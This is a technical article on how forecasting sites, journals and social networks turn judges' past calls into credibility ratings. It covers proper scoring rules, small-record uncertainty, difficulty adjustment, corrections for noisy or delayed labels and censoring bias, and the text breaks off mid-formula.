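# Late and Unreliable Outcomes in Judging Reviewers, Forecasters and Content

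## How past judgements become a credibility estimate

Editors, forecasting sites and social networks have to decide whose judgements to rely on before they can check them. A common method is to record each judge's past judgements, compare them with what turned out to be true, and summarise the comparison as a credibility estimate, a number that measures how reliable a person, model or source is. The judges may be forecasters, who assign probabilities to future events; peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a colleague's manuscript; or volunteers on a social network, who write short notes correcting misleading posts or rate other people's notes.

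*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, includes a question that illustrates the process. On 1 July 2026, how likely is it that the first official estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the quarter before? Suppose a forecaster answers 70%. Ideally, her answer would be checked against whether growth actually picked up, which is the target outcome. Nobody observes that directly, so the forecasting site uses a proxy label based on the figure in the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August. The label is Yes if the figure is above 0.6% and No otherwise. A formula turns her forecast and the label into a score, which is recorded with her earlier ones. The site then gives her next forecast a little more weight than it would have done if the label is Yes, or a little less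 if it is No.

The chain can fail at the label in three ways. The label may be wrong, because statisticians revise first estimates and a revision can land on the other side of 0.6%. It may also be late, and six weeks is a short wait. In July 2024, a panel of "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) answered 90 questions from prediction platforms for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that only 57 of those questions had resolved two years later. Finally, the label may be missing, as when an editor rejects a paper and nobody tests its claim.

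Suppose for the moment that every label is correct, prompt and present. Estimating credibility is still harder than it looks.

### Scoring a call

Accuracy is the share of calls that match the label. For a judge who only says "accept" or "reject", it may be the only measure available. For probabilities, the usual convention counts anything from 50% up as a Yes, which discards most of the information in the forecast. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit, and someone who believes 60% loses nothing by reporting 100%. For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, would keep accuracy as a sanity check and never as the main measure.

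The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. The forecaster with 70% on British growth scores 0.09 if the label is Yes and 0.49 if it is No; somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters, who under other schemes could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by saying what they expected. (The original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.)

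Why hedging does not pay takes two lines. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what she reports. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper.

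Some natural-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rolling a six is 17% would score about 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. Two forecasters who said 99% and 99.9% and were wrong have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 100% and was wrong scores minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise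 their average, so Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

A good score on either rule doesn't prove that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But the less calibrated of two forecasters can be the more useful one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but quite uninformative. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. She is less well calibrated on these hundred questions but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. That is mostly what one wants from a single number, but a user who plans to weigh a stated 10% against what is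 at stake should check calibration separately.

Strict properness also depends on how the score is used. A bonus in proportion to the score preserves the incentive for honesty, but a prize for first place does not. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a player in third place with a few matches left should exaggerate their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of one 2022 contest, who admitted choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance of each being right. Transforming the score can also remove strict properness. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier), and described it as strictly proper because it preserves rankings. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index falls in a straight line as the distance between forecast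 and outcome grows, which makes it the same rule as in the die example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error. Any system that uses a cut-off or a top-ten list to turn scores into trust also weakens the incentive for honesty, even if the underlying rule is strictly proper.

### From a record to a rating

The simplest rating is the share of a judge's past calls that were correct. A newcomer with nine correct calls out of ten would be rated at 90%, but ten cases are weak evidence for such a high rating, particularly if most judges are right about 60% of the time. The standard correction starts with a belief about how accurate judges are in general, then adjusts the estimate for each judge based on their record.

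Write θ for the judge's true accuracy. A beta distribution with parameters a and b gives θ a prior density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Observing k correct calls in n multiplies that by θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). The product is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior in effect adds *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the judge's record. Beta(6,4), for example, adds ten imaginary cases, six of them right. The newcomer, with 9 right out of 10, is then rated (6 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 0.75, halfway between the general rate of 0.60 and her own 0.90. A veteran with 80 right out of 100 gets 86/110, or 0.78, and ranks above her despite the lower raw share. The newcomer's 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and a system that stores only the mean cannot distinguish it from a 0.75 based on a thousand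 cases.

The prior should ideally be based on how accuracy actually varies among judges of the same kind. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied the formula to online traders with a flat prior, a = b = 1, which treats every accuracy as equally likely at the start. With that prior, seven good outcomes and one bad one give an estimate of 8/10 = 0.80. With Beta(6,4), the same record gives 13/18 ≈ 0.72. Both estimates are correct given their assumptions about the population, and with only eight cases those assumptions still have a large effect.

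Jøsang and Ismail also gradually reduce the weight of old evidence because people change. Each time a new outcome arrives, the system multiplies the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The drawback is that with a factor of 0.9, the whole record can never count for more than ten new outcomes, however long the judge has been working.

### How long a record has to be

Ten cases are far too few to tell a good judge from a fairly good one. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 70%, each on a separate set of n cases. The variance of the gap between their observed accuracies is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n, or 0.37/n. For a gap of ten percentage points to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.37/0.01 = 148 outcomes per judge, even if every outcome is labelled correctly. With 148 outcomes each, the observed gap will still fall short of two standard errors about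 half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors takes about 300 outcomes per judge.

Most real records are shorter. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected forecasts with written reasons from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and dropped everyone with fewer than five. The 92% of forecasters with 50 or fewer forecasts averaged 10.3 each. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from a record of that length has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

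Probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong calls, but Brier scores from short records are still unreliable. MacKay considers two forecasters predicting a series of 50–50 events, one who knows the true odds and one who is ten percentage points off on every question. The error worsens the second forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves it by about 0.1. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. For real events, whose true probabilities are unknown, MacKay shows that if two forecasters' predictions typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. With δ = 0.1 and N = 100, a gap below 0.02 is weak evidence that one forecaster is better. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over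 64 matches, ahead of a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and he attributes the win to luck.

The top performers on large benchmarks are also hard to rank. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the test of whether the leading AI system was as accurate as the superforecasters. This result is compatible with equal accuracy or a modest gap in either direction.

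A track record is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests, for two further reasons. First, cases are often not independent. Paleka and colleagues note that many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who guessed that one result correctly could look brilliant on dozens of them. Second, people usually look at the winners. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that if a contest with 200 entrants and ten questions rewards the top three, luck may explain the result as much as skill does. The beta formula helps here because it pulls short, spectacular records towards the average.

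### Hard cases and easy cases

Everything so far assumes that the judges faced equally difficult cases. They seldom do, and differences in difficulty can affect scores far more than skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores among seven language models to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models is a small panel, and a wider range of ability would raise the second figure. Still, a forecaster who may choose her questions can clearly improve her average more by choosing easier ones than by putting more thought into her forecasts.

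The reason is the p(1 − p) term left over in the two-line proof. A forecaster who knows the true probability and reports it still expects to score 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on a 5% event. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, so her average is 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers her average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives her an overall average of about 0.10. The second forecaster looks clearly better, though most people would find the first one's achievement more impressive.

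The cleanest remedy is to have everyone judge the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when this is done. Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring an answer to every question or filling each gap with the crowd's median forecast. Sharing cases can also shorten the wait for enough outcomes to tell two judges apart. If the 70% judge is right only on cases the 80% judge also gets right, the number of cases needed for the difference between them to reach two standard errors falls from 148 to 36, because a case on which both succeed or both fail adds no noise to the comparison.

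Where judges choose their own cases, a system has to estimate difficulty and take it out. Zong and colleagues subtract the average Brier score on each question and divide by the spread. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd's median at the moment of the forecast. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. ForecastBench's version, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out, is

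adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty.

For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For other questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty by treating each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. *An IRT forecasting model* uses the same idea from school testing, where item response theory estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Subtracting a number that the forecaster cannot influence keeps a proper score proper, but according to Gneiting and Raftery, dividing by a reference forecast's score, as the older "skill scores" of meteorology do, generally does not.

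Adjusting for question difficulty seems worthwhile. Dominus cites a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which rankings on the difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment depends on overlap between the questions that forecasters answer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, then the best model on their leaderboard, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other models that had answered some of GPT-4.5's questions and some of the superforecasters'.

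It also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everybody. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full amount therefore makes anyone who answered mostly hard questions look better than they are. For the superforecasters, the distortion was only 0.0006 on the adjusted score, because their mix of questions happened to balance out. A journal that sends each manuscript to two or three reviewers cannot assume that the difficulty of each reviewer's manuscripts will balance out too, and it has few opinions per paper from which to estimate that difficulty.

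## What wrong labels do to scores

Suppose now that one label in ten is wrong, and that the errors are random: they strike true and false claims equally often, whatever the judge said. A judge's call then matches the label in two situations, when both are right and when both are wrong. For a judge with true accuracy a and labels with error rate e, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

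Any gap between two judges therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With e = 10%, true accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 74% and 66%. The better judge still scores higher on average, but more outcomes are needed to show it. By the same calculation as before, a gap of two standard errors now requires about 261 outcomes per judge instead of 148. The number rises to about 504 with 20% of labels wrong and about 1,200 with 30%.

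Random errors do more harm when the judges' labels come from different sources. A judge who is right 80% of the time in a field where 20% of labels are wrong has a measured accuracy of 68%, which is lower than that of a judge who is right 70% of the time in a field with perfect labels. More data cannot fix this, because a longer record only makes the 68% estimate more precise.

### Errors that run mostly one way

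Many checks err more in one direction than the other. A small follow-up study, for example, may often miss a real effect but seldom confirm a false one. The chance that a true case is labelled false is e1, and the chance that a false case is labelled true is e0. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of error class-conditional noise. The paper is about training AI classifiers on mislabelled examples, but the same mathematics applies to human judges.

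Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking even when nobody is favoured. Suppose half of all claims are true, 30% of true claims are labelled false (e1 = 30%), and no false claims are labelled true (e0 = 0). Carol recognises 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, so her accuracy is 80%. Dan recognises 70% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones, so his accuracy is 77.5%. Scored against the faulty labels, Carol gets 68% and Dan gets 71.5%. The errors all fall on true claims, where they cut Carol's lead from 20 points to 8, while Dan's 15-point lead on false claims is unchanged.

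Judges who want to match such labels should also call a claim true only if its probability exceeds (½ − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1), according to the formula of Natarajan and colleagues. Here that threshold is 71% instead of 50%. Natarajan and colleagues correct for this by weighting the mistakes. A mismatch with a "true" label has weight (1 + e1 − e0)/2, and a mismatch with a "false" label has weight (1 − e1 + e0)/2. In the example those weights are 0.65 and 0.35, since "false" labels are less reliable. Carol's average penalty is then 0.123 and Dan's is 0.131, so she again scores better than Dan.

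### Why noisy labels reward hedging

For probability forecasts, wrong labels change the best thing to report. A strictly proper score rewards a forecaster for stating the true chance of whatever the system scores, and the system scores the label. If she believes the event has probability p, the chance of a Yes label is

r = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0.

If 5% of positive outcomes are recorded as negative and 5% of negative outcomes as positive, a forecaster who believes an event is 98% likely does best by reporting 93.2%, and one who believes it is 2% likely should report 6.8%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same linear relationship for AI classifiers. When they are trained on faulty labels, their estimates shift from the probability of the true label (p) to the probability of the recorded label (r).

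How much an honest forecaster loses depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) contains a decomposition that shows why. With symmetric error, the expected penalty on noisy labels equals

(1 − 2e) × (expected penalty on true labels) + e × (penalty if Yes + penalty if No).

The last term is a surcharge that depends only on the report. With e = 5% it comes to the following, with the log score's sign reversed so that lower is better:

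| Report | Surcharge, Brier score | Surcharge, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| 98% | 0.048 | 0.197 |
| 99.9% | 0.050 | 0.345 |

Under the Brier score, the extra penalty from wrong labels levels off as confidence rises, because the penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1. Under the log score it keeps growing, so wrong labels add the most to the penalties of people who were both confident and right. For example, if each event in a series has a 99.9% chance of happening, an expert who says 99.9% has an average log penalty of 0.008 on true labels, against 0.054 for a cautious rival who says 95%. With 5% of labels wrong, the expert's penalty rises to 0.353 and the rival's to 0.201. The rival also does better under the Brier score with these wrong labels, but only slightly, at 0.048 against 0.051.

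A scoring rule is immune to symmetric label noise if the penalties under the two possible labels add up to the same total for every report. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) builds on this condition. Plain accuracy meets it, because a call is wrong under exactly one of the two labels, and so does the rule in the Metaculus die example, which rewards dishonest forecasts. No strictly proper score can meet it. A forecaster who believes 50% expects a penalty of half the total, so if the total never varied, every report would be equally good for her, and a strictly proper score has to make 50% her best report. Anyone who wants honest probabilities therefore has to correct the score for the noise.

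### Errors that favour one judge

The label errors discussed so far were unrelated to the judges' answers. Errors that are related to those answers do much more damage. Suppose A and B judge the same 100 cases, and A is right on 80 and B on 85. Ten labels are wrong, each matching a mistake by A on a case where B was right. A's score rises to 90 and B's falls to 75, so A wrongly ranks above B.

If the ten errors in a hundred had been random, B would still have led, by 78 to 74 on average. Here the errors favor A and turn its five-point deficit into a fifteen-point lead. Three such errors would have been enough to put A ahead, by 83 to 82. A thousand cases with the same pattern of errors would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

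Wrong labels can favor one forecaster over another even when nobody cheats. A misleading news story may convince both forecaster A and the person who declares the outcome. A then gets credit for the wrong answer, while forecaster B, who distrusted the story, is marked down. A reviewer whose own vote helps decide the official verdict has the same advantage.

### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known and the errors don't favour anyone, a system can recover the score it would have given on true labels, at least on average. Let S(p,1) and S(p,0) be the scores that a forecast p would get if the truth were Yes or No. The task is to find two replacement scores, R(p,1) for a Yes label and R(p,0) for a No label, that average out to the right value in either case:

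(1 − e1)R(p,1) + e1R(p,0) = S(p,1) if the truth is Yes,
e0R(p,1) + (1 − e0)R(p,0) = S(p,0) if the truth is No.

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

R(p,1) = [(1 − e0)S(p,1) − e1S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1),
R(p,0) = [(1 − e1)S(p,0) − e0S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

The first equation holds because, in the sum (1 − e1)R(p,1) + e1R(p,0), the S(p,0) terms cancel and the coefficient of S(p,1) is [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1]/(1 − e0 − e1), which equals 1. The other equation works the same way.

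Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction for training classifiers. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) applied it to forecasters and showed that it restores strict properness, so that someone who believes 98% should report 98%.

For that forecast, with 5% label error in both directions, the Brier score on true labels is 0.0004 for Yes and 0.9604 for No. The corrected scores are −0.053 for a Yes label and 1.014 for a No label. If the truth is Yes, the forecaster gets −0.053 95% of the time and 1.014 5% of the time, which averages 0.0004. Without the correction, she would have averaged 0.048. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected penalty can fall below zero even when the original cannot, as happens here with the squared error. Because a single corrected score means little, only the average is worth reading.

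The method extends to questions with more than two outcomes. A table then gives the chance of each label for each true outcome, and inverting the table gives the corrected scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a label with three possible values is right half the time and shows each of the two wrong outcomes a quarter of the time. The corrected score is three times the score for the recorded outcome minus the scores for the other two. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger table needs far more data to estimate, and that "outcome 2" on one question may have little in common with "outcome 2" on the next.

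The correction removes bias at the price of more variance. For a fixed forecast, Liu and colleagues give the variance as

P(1 − P) × [S(p,1) − S(p,0)]² / (1 − e0 − e1)²,

where P is the chance of a Yes label. For an event with a true chance of 50% and symmetric errors, P stays at one half, so only the denominator matters. Compared with perfect labels, the variance is 1.23 times as large at 5% error, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A system needs that many times more cases for an equally precise average. When e0 + e1 reaches 1, the label is independent of the truth and there is nothing left to recover.

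The correction also doesn't recover the information that the errors destroyed. For plain accuracy with symmetric noise, it only shifts and rescales the result, so a measured 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.10)/0.8, or the true 80%. It increases the gap between two judges and the standard error by the same factor, so separating the 80% judge from the 70% judge still takes 261 outcomes each. The correction does make judges from fields with different error rates comparable.

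Applying the correction to the record of A and B makes matters worse. With a symmetric error rate of 10%, A's 90 becomes (0.90 − 0.10)/0.8, or 100%, and B's 75 becomes 81%. The formula assumes that, given the truth, the label is independent of what the judge knew, and Liu and colleagues state this as a condition of their theorem. We can't tell from the error rate alone whether the condition holds, because harmless and harmful labels can both be wrong 10% of the time. An independent check of the cases on which A and B disagreed would help, because only those cases affect the comparison.

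### When the error rates are themselves wrong

The betting scheme in Chen, Liu and Wang's *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2019) deliberately scores each participant against a randomly altered copy of the outcome, then corrects the score so that expected payoffs stay the same. Chen, Liu and Wang know the error rates exactly because they choose them, but a journal or forecasting site has to estimate its error rates from a sample of carefully checked cases or from other judges' answers.

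Suppose the real rates are 5% both ways and the forecaster believes 98%. If the system assumes estimated rates ê1 and ê0, her best report is

(r − ê0)/(1 − ê0 − ê1).

With no correction, her best report is 93.2%. If the system assumes that 2% of labels are wrong, her best report is 95%, so too small a correction still rewards hedging, but less than no correction does. If it assumes 10%, the formula gives 104%, so her best report is 100% and the system rewards exaggeration.

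Overcorrection is dangerous with the log score. In the last example, a forecaster could raise her expected score without limit by moving closer to 100%, because the formula subtracts a share of the very large penalty she would have received for being wrong. The original lemma of Natarajan and colleagues covers only bounded scores. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before computing log scores. A system that corrects log scores needs some similar limit on forecasts.

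Underestimating the error rate by the same amount does more harm when labels are worse. If the system's estimate is two percentage points too low, a forecaster who believes an event is 98% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 96.0% when the real rate is 5%, but 93.6% when it is 30%. Liu and colleagues prove that if each estimated rate is off by at most ε, and ε is small, the corrected score is off by at most 12ε/(1 − e0 − e1)² times the largest possible score. The constant is too loose to be of practical use, but the squared denominator is informative because it means that noisy labels need better estimates of the error rates as well as more cases.

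They also tried the method on 14 sets of real forecasts and quiz answers, using other participants' answers both as the labels and to estimate the error rates. The corrected penalties rose roughly linearly with the true ones but were about 20% too low, so participants looked better than they were. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because they make a forecaster agree with her peers more often than the formula allows for. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, however.

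Error rates also differ from case to case. Suppose half the cases have perfect labels, the other half have 10% error, and the system corrects every score using the average rate of 5%. A judge who is right 80% of the time gets a corrected accuracy of 83% if they took only the clean cases, and 77% if they took only the noisy ones. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, defend a single rate as a linear approximation to varying ones. That seems reasonable when all judges get the same mix of cases, but much less so when they choose their own. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalises the correction to give each case its own error rates, but this requires knowing those rates.

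### When the outcome is a number

When the target outcome is a quantity, such as the true growth of an economy, the proxy is an imperfect measurement of it. Even a noisy proxy can rank forecasters correctly without correction if the score suits it and the measurement is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average given everything known when the forecasts were made.

The best-studied example is volatility, the variance of a share's daily return, which nobody can observe even afterwards. If returns average zero, the day's squared return is an unbiased but very rough measurement of the variance. With normally distributed returns, its typical error is about 1.4 times the variance. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, asked which scoring methods would rank forecasts correctly despite such errors.

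Patton examined nine scoring methods that researchers were using to compare volatility forecasts and worked out which forecast each one favours. Only two favour the true variance. With normal returns, the forecasts favoured by the other seven range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times the true variance. One popular method compares the square roots of the forecast and the outcome so that a few days with extreme returns don't dominate the result. Under that method, a forecaster who reported the exact variance would lose to one who reported 64% of it. Patton suggests that such distortions explain why published comparisons of volatility models so often contradict one another.

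Squared error is one of the two that work, for a simple reason. If two forecasters say x₁ and x₂ and the measurement is y, the difference between their squared errors is

(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = x₁² − x₂² − 2y(x₁ − x₂).

The measurement y appears only once, multiplied by a constant, so the expected difference depends on y only through its average. An unbiased proxy has the same average as the truth, so using it leaves the expected difference unchanged.

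Absolute error can favor the less accurate forecaster when measurements are noisy, even if they are right on average. Suppose the true value is 10, and the instrument reads 8 two-thirds of the time and 14 one-third of the time, which averages 10. A forecaster who says 10 has an average absolute error of 2.67, while one who says 8 has an average of 2.00 and so scores better. The average squared errors are 8 for the forecaster who says 10 and 12 for the one who says 8. Squared error therefore favors the accurate forecaster by 4, the same margin as with a perfect instrument.

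The other scoring rule that works is known as QLIKE. It is y/x − log(y/x) − 1, where x is the forecast, so it depends only on the ratio of measurement to forecast. Both belong to a family with the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is any strictly convex function. Squared error comes from φ(x) = x² and QLIKE from φ(x) = −log x. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that this family is the complete list: under an unbiased proxy, these scores preserve the ranking and even the expected margin, and no others do.

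All of them reward forecasts of the mean. Forecasts of a median or another quantile, such as the level that growth will exceed nine times in ten, lack that protection, because noise spreads out the measurements and can shift the quantiles even when the mean stays the same. Symmetric noise can do this too. If a quantity is 0 with probability 60% and 10 with probability 40%, its median is 0. Add an error of plus or minus 1 with equal chances and the median becomes 1, so absolute error now favours a forecaster who says 1. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that for quantiles, the proxy must have the same distribution as the truth. They advise extreme caution with the many published comparisons that used absolute error to rank forecasts of inflation and GDP. Researchers often chose absolute error because it is less sensitive to outliers.

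*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2022) extends the result from the mean of a quantity to the mean of a transformed quantity, such as the square or cube of a return, as long as the proxy is unbiased for the transformed quantity. It also covers ratios of two such means, with a separate proxy for each.

None of this applies to yes-or-no questions about a noisy number. Suppose the published growth figure is unbiased, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, and the question is whether growth exceeds 0.6%. If true growth is 0.7%, the label is wrong 31% of the time. If true growth is 1.0%, it is wrong 2% of the time. The measurement error has the same distribution in both cases, but the cut-off makes the label's error rate depend on how close true growth is to 0.6%. Asking for the expected growth rate and scoring the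 answers by squared error would avoid the problem.

The Brier score is a squared error, so an unbiased label would work for it too. Ordinary faulty labels are biased. With 5% error in each direction, the label for an event with a 98% chance averages 93.2%. The surrogate correction is equivalent to replacing the label z, coded 0 or 1, with (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1). At the same error rate, this replaces 1 with 1.056 and 0 with −0.056. The new values average to the true outcome, and squared distance from them ranks forecasters just as the corrected Brier score does.

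### Better measurements and biased ones

Among unbiased proxies, the less variable ones give more precise comparisons. In the formula for squared errors, the noise in the difference is 2(x₁ − x₂) times the noise in y, so halving the variance of the measurement halves the variance of the comparison. For volatility, the usual way to reduce the noise is to add up squared returns over short intervals within the day. In Patton's simplest model, using the 78 five-minute intervals of a New York trading day cuts the variance of the measurement error by a factor of 78.

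Holzmann and Klar show the effect in a simulation in which four models made 1,000 daily forecasts of volatility. The model that generated the data led the other three by only 0.8 to 1.0 standard errors when forecasts were scored against squared daily returns. Its lead was 3.5 to 4.0 standard errors against five-minute returns, and 4.4 to 5.6 with QLIKE in place of squared error. These figures come from one simulated series, but repeated runs gave a similar pattern. The evidence from real prices is weaker. On 1,261 days of Bitcoin returns, finer data made little difference under squared error but helped considerably under QLIKE.

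A proxy can even be better for scoring forecasts than the outcome itself. The daily return is the actual outcome, but it includes luck that no forecaster could foresee, and the five-minute returns average out some of that luck.

A study of economic growth forecasts found a similar result. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared professional forecasts of American GDP growth made one quarter ahead with those made two and four quarters ahead. The one-quarter forecasts should be better because they were made later. The evidence for this was more convincing when Hoga and Dimitriadis measured growth by combining spending and income data than when they used a less precise series.

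Noise in the proxy can change forecasters' scores even when it preserves their ranking. It raises everybody's average squared error, so forecasters in a badly measured field look worse than equally good ones elsewhere. Two sound scores can also rank imperfect forecasts differently. Using 2,500 days of IBM returns, Patton found that one standard industry model did significantly better than another on QLIKE but slightly worse on squared error, where the difference was not significant.

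The hedging problem also arises when forecasters give a probability distribution over a range of values. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log penalty is log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), leaving out a constant. Measurement error with variance ω² adds ω²/(2σ²) on average, which is largest for the narrowest forecasts. If ω = 1, the average increase is 2 for a forecaster with σ = 0.5 and 0.125 for one with σ = 2. Subtracting ω² from the squared error removes this average increase. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses a correction of this kind by Ferro and proposes an alternative that uses the likely true values given the measurement. The alternative varies less from case to case, but it requires a model of how the true values are distributed.

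All of these results for numbers fail if the proxy is biased. If true growth is 2.0% and the measurement averages 2.3%, a forecaster who says 2.5% will beat one who says 2.0%, and a more precise measurement with the same bias will only establish the wrong result sooner. It is hard to guarantee an unbiased proxy even where data are plentiful. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, argue that the standard proxy for volatility, which is calculated from intraday data, is probably biased in practice.

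## Early reports and other early signals of late outcomes

A site that updates its ratings every week has to calculate them while many outcomes are still unknown. If it scores only what has resolved so far, its scores for questions about whether something will happen before a deadline can be badly biased, even if every label is correct.

### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a site asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within a year?", and 30 of the events occur, spread evenly over the year. A question resolves Yes on the day the event occurs, but can resolve No only at the deadline. After six months, 15 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. A forecaster who always says 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, and one who always says 30% has a score of 0.49. At the end of the year, their scores are 0.57 and 0.21.

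The 85 open questions are censored, meaning the site computes the scores before it observes their outcomes. Waiting until eleven months doesn't help, because every resolved question is still a Yes and the scores are still 0.01 and 0.49.

A site that continually opens new questions mixes finished and unfinished batches, which makes the bias smaller but harder to notice. If it has opened 100 such questions at the start of every month for two years, 1,465 have resolved, 38% of them as Yes. The forecasts of someone who correctly said 30% throughout look eight points too low.

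In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low as long as some deadlines lay in the future. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, collected in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still ahead, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including them raised the frequency of Yes outcomes for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. This distortion is modest, and Metaculus corrects for it in its public track record, but it would be much larger on a young site with mostly long-range questions.

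The simplest remedy is to group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline, even if some questions resolve earlier. This removes the bias completely, but the wait can be very long. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck around Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. The forecast runs until 2038, so it can't be scored until then, even though it already looks like a miss.

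The other remedy is to ask forecasters when the event will happen. Each forecaster gives a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each date. An open question then provides evidence too, because the event has not happened so far. In the example, suppose both forecasters spread their probabilities evenly over the year, so the first gave 45% for the first six months and the second gave 15%. Over all 100 questions, their six-month Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the better forecaster already leads.

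A site can also score the whole curve up to the present. If F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and τ is the cut-off, the penalty is

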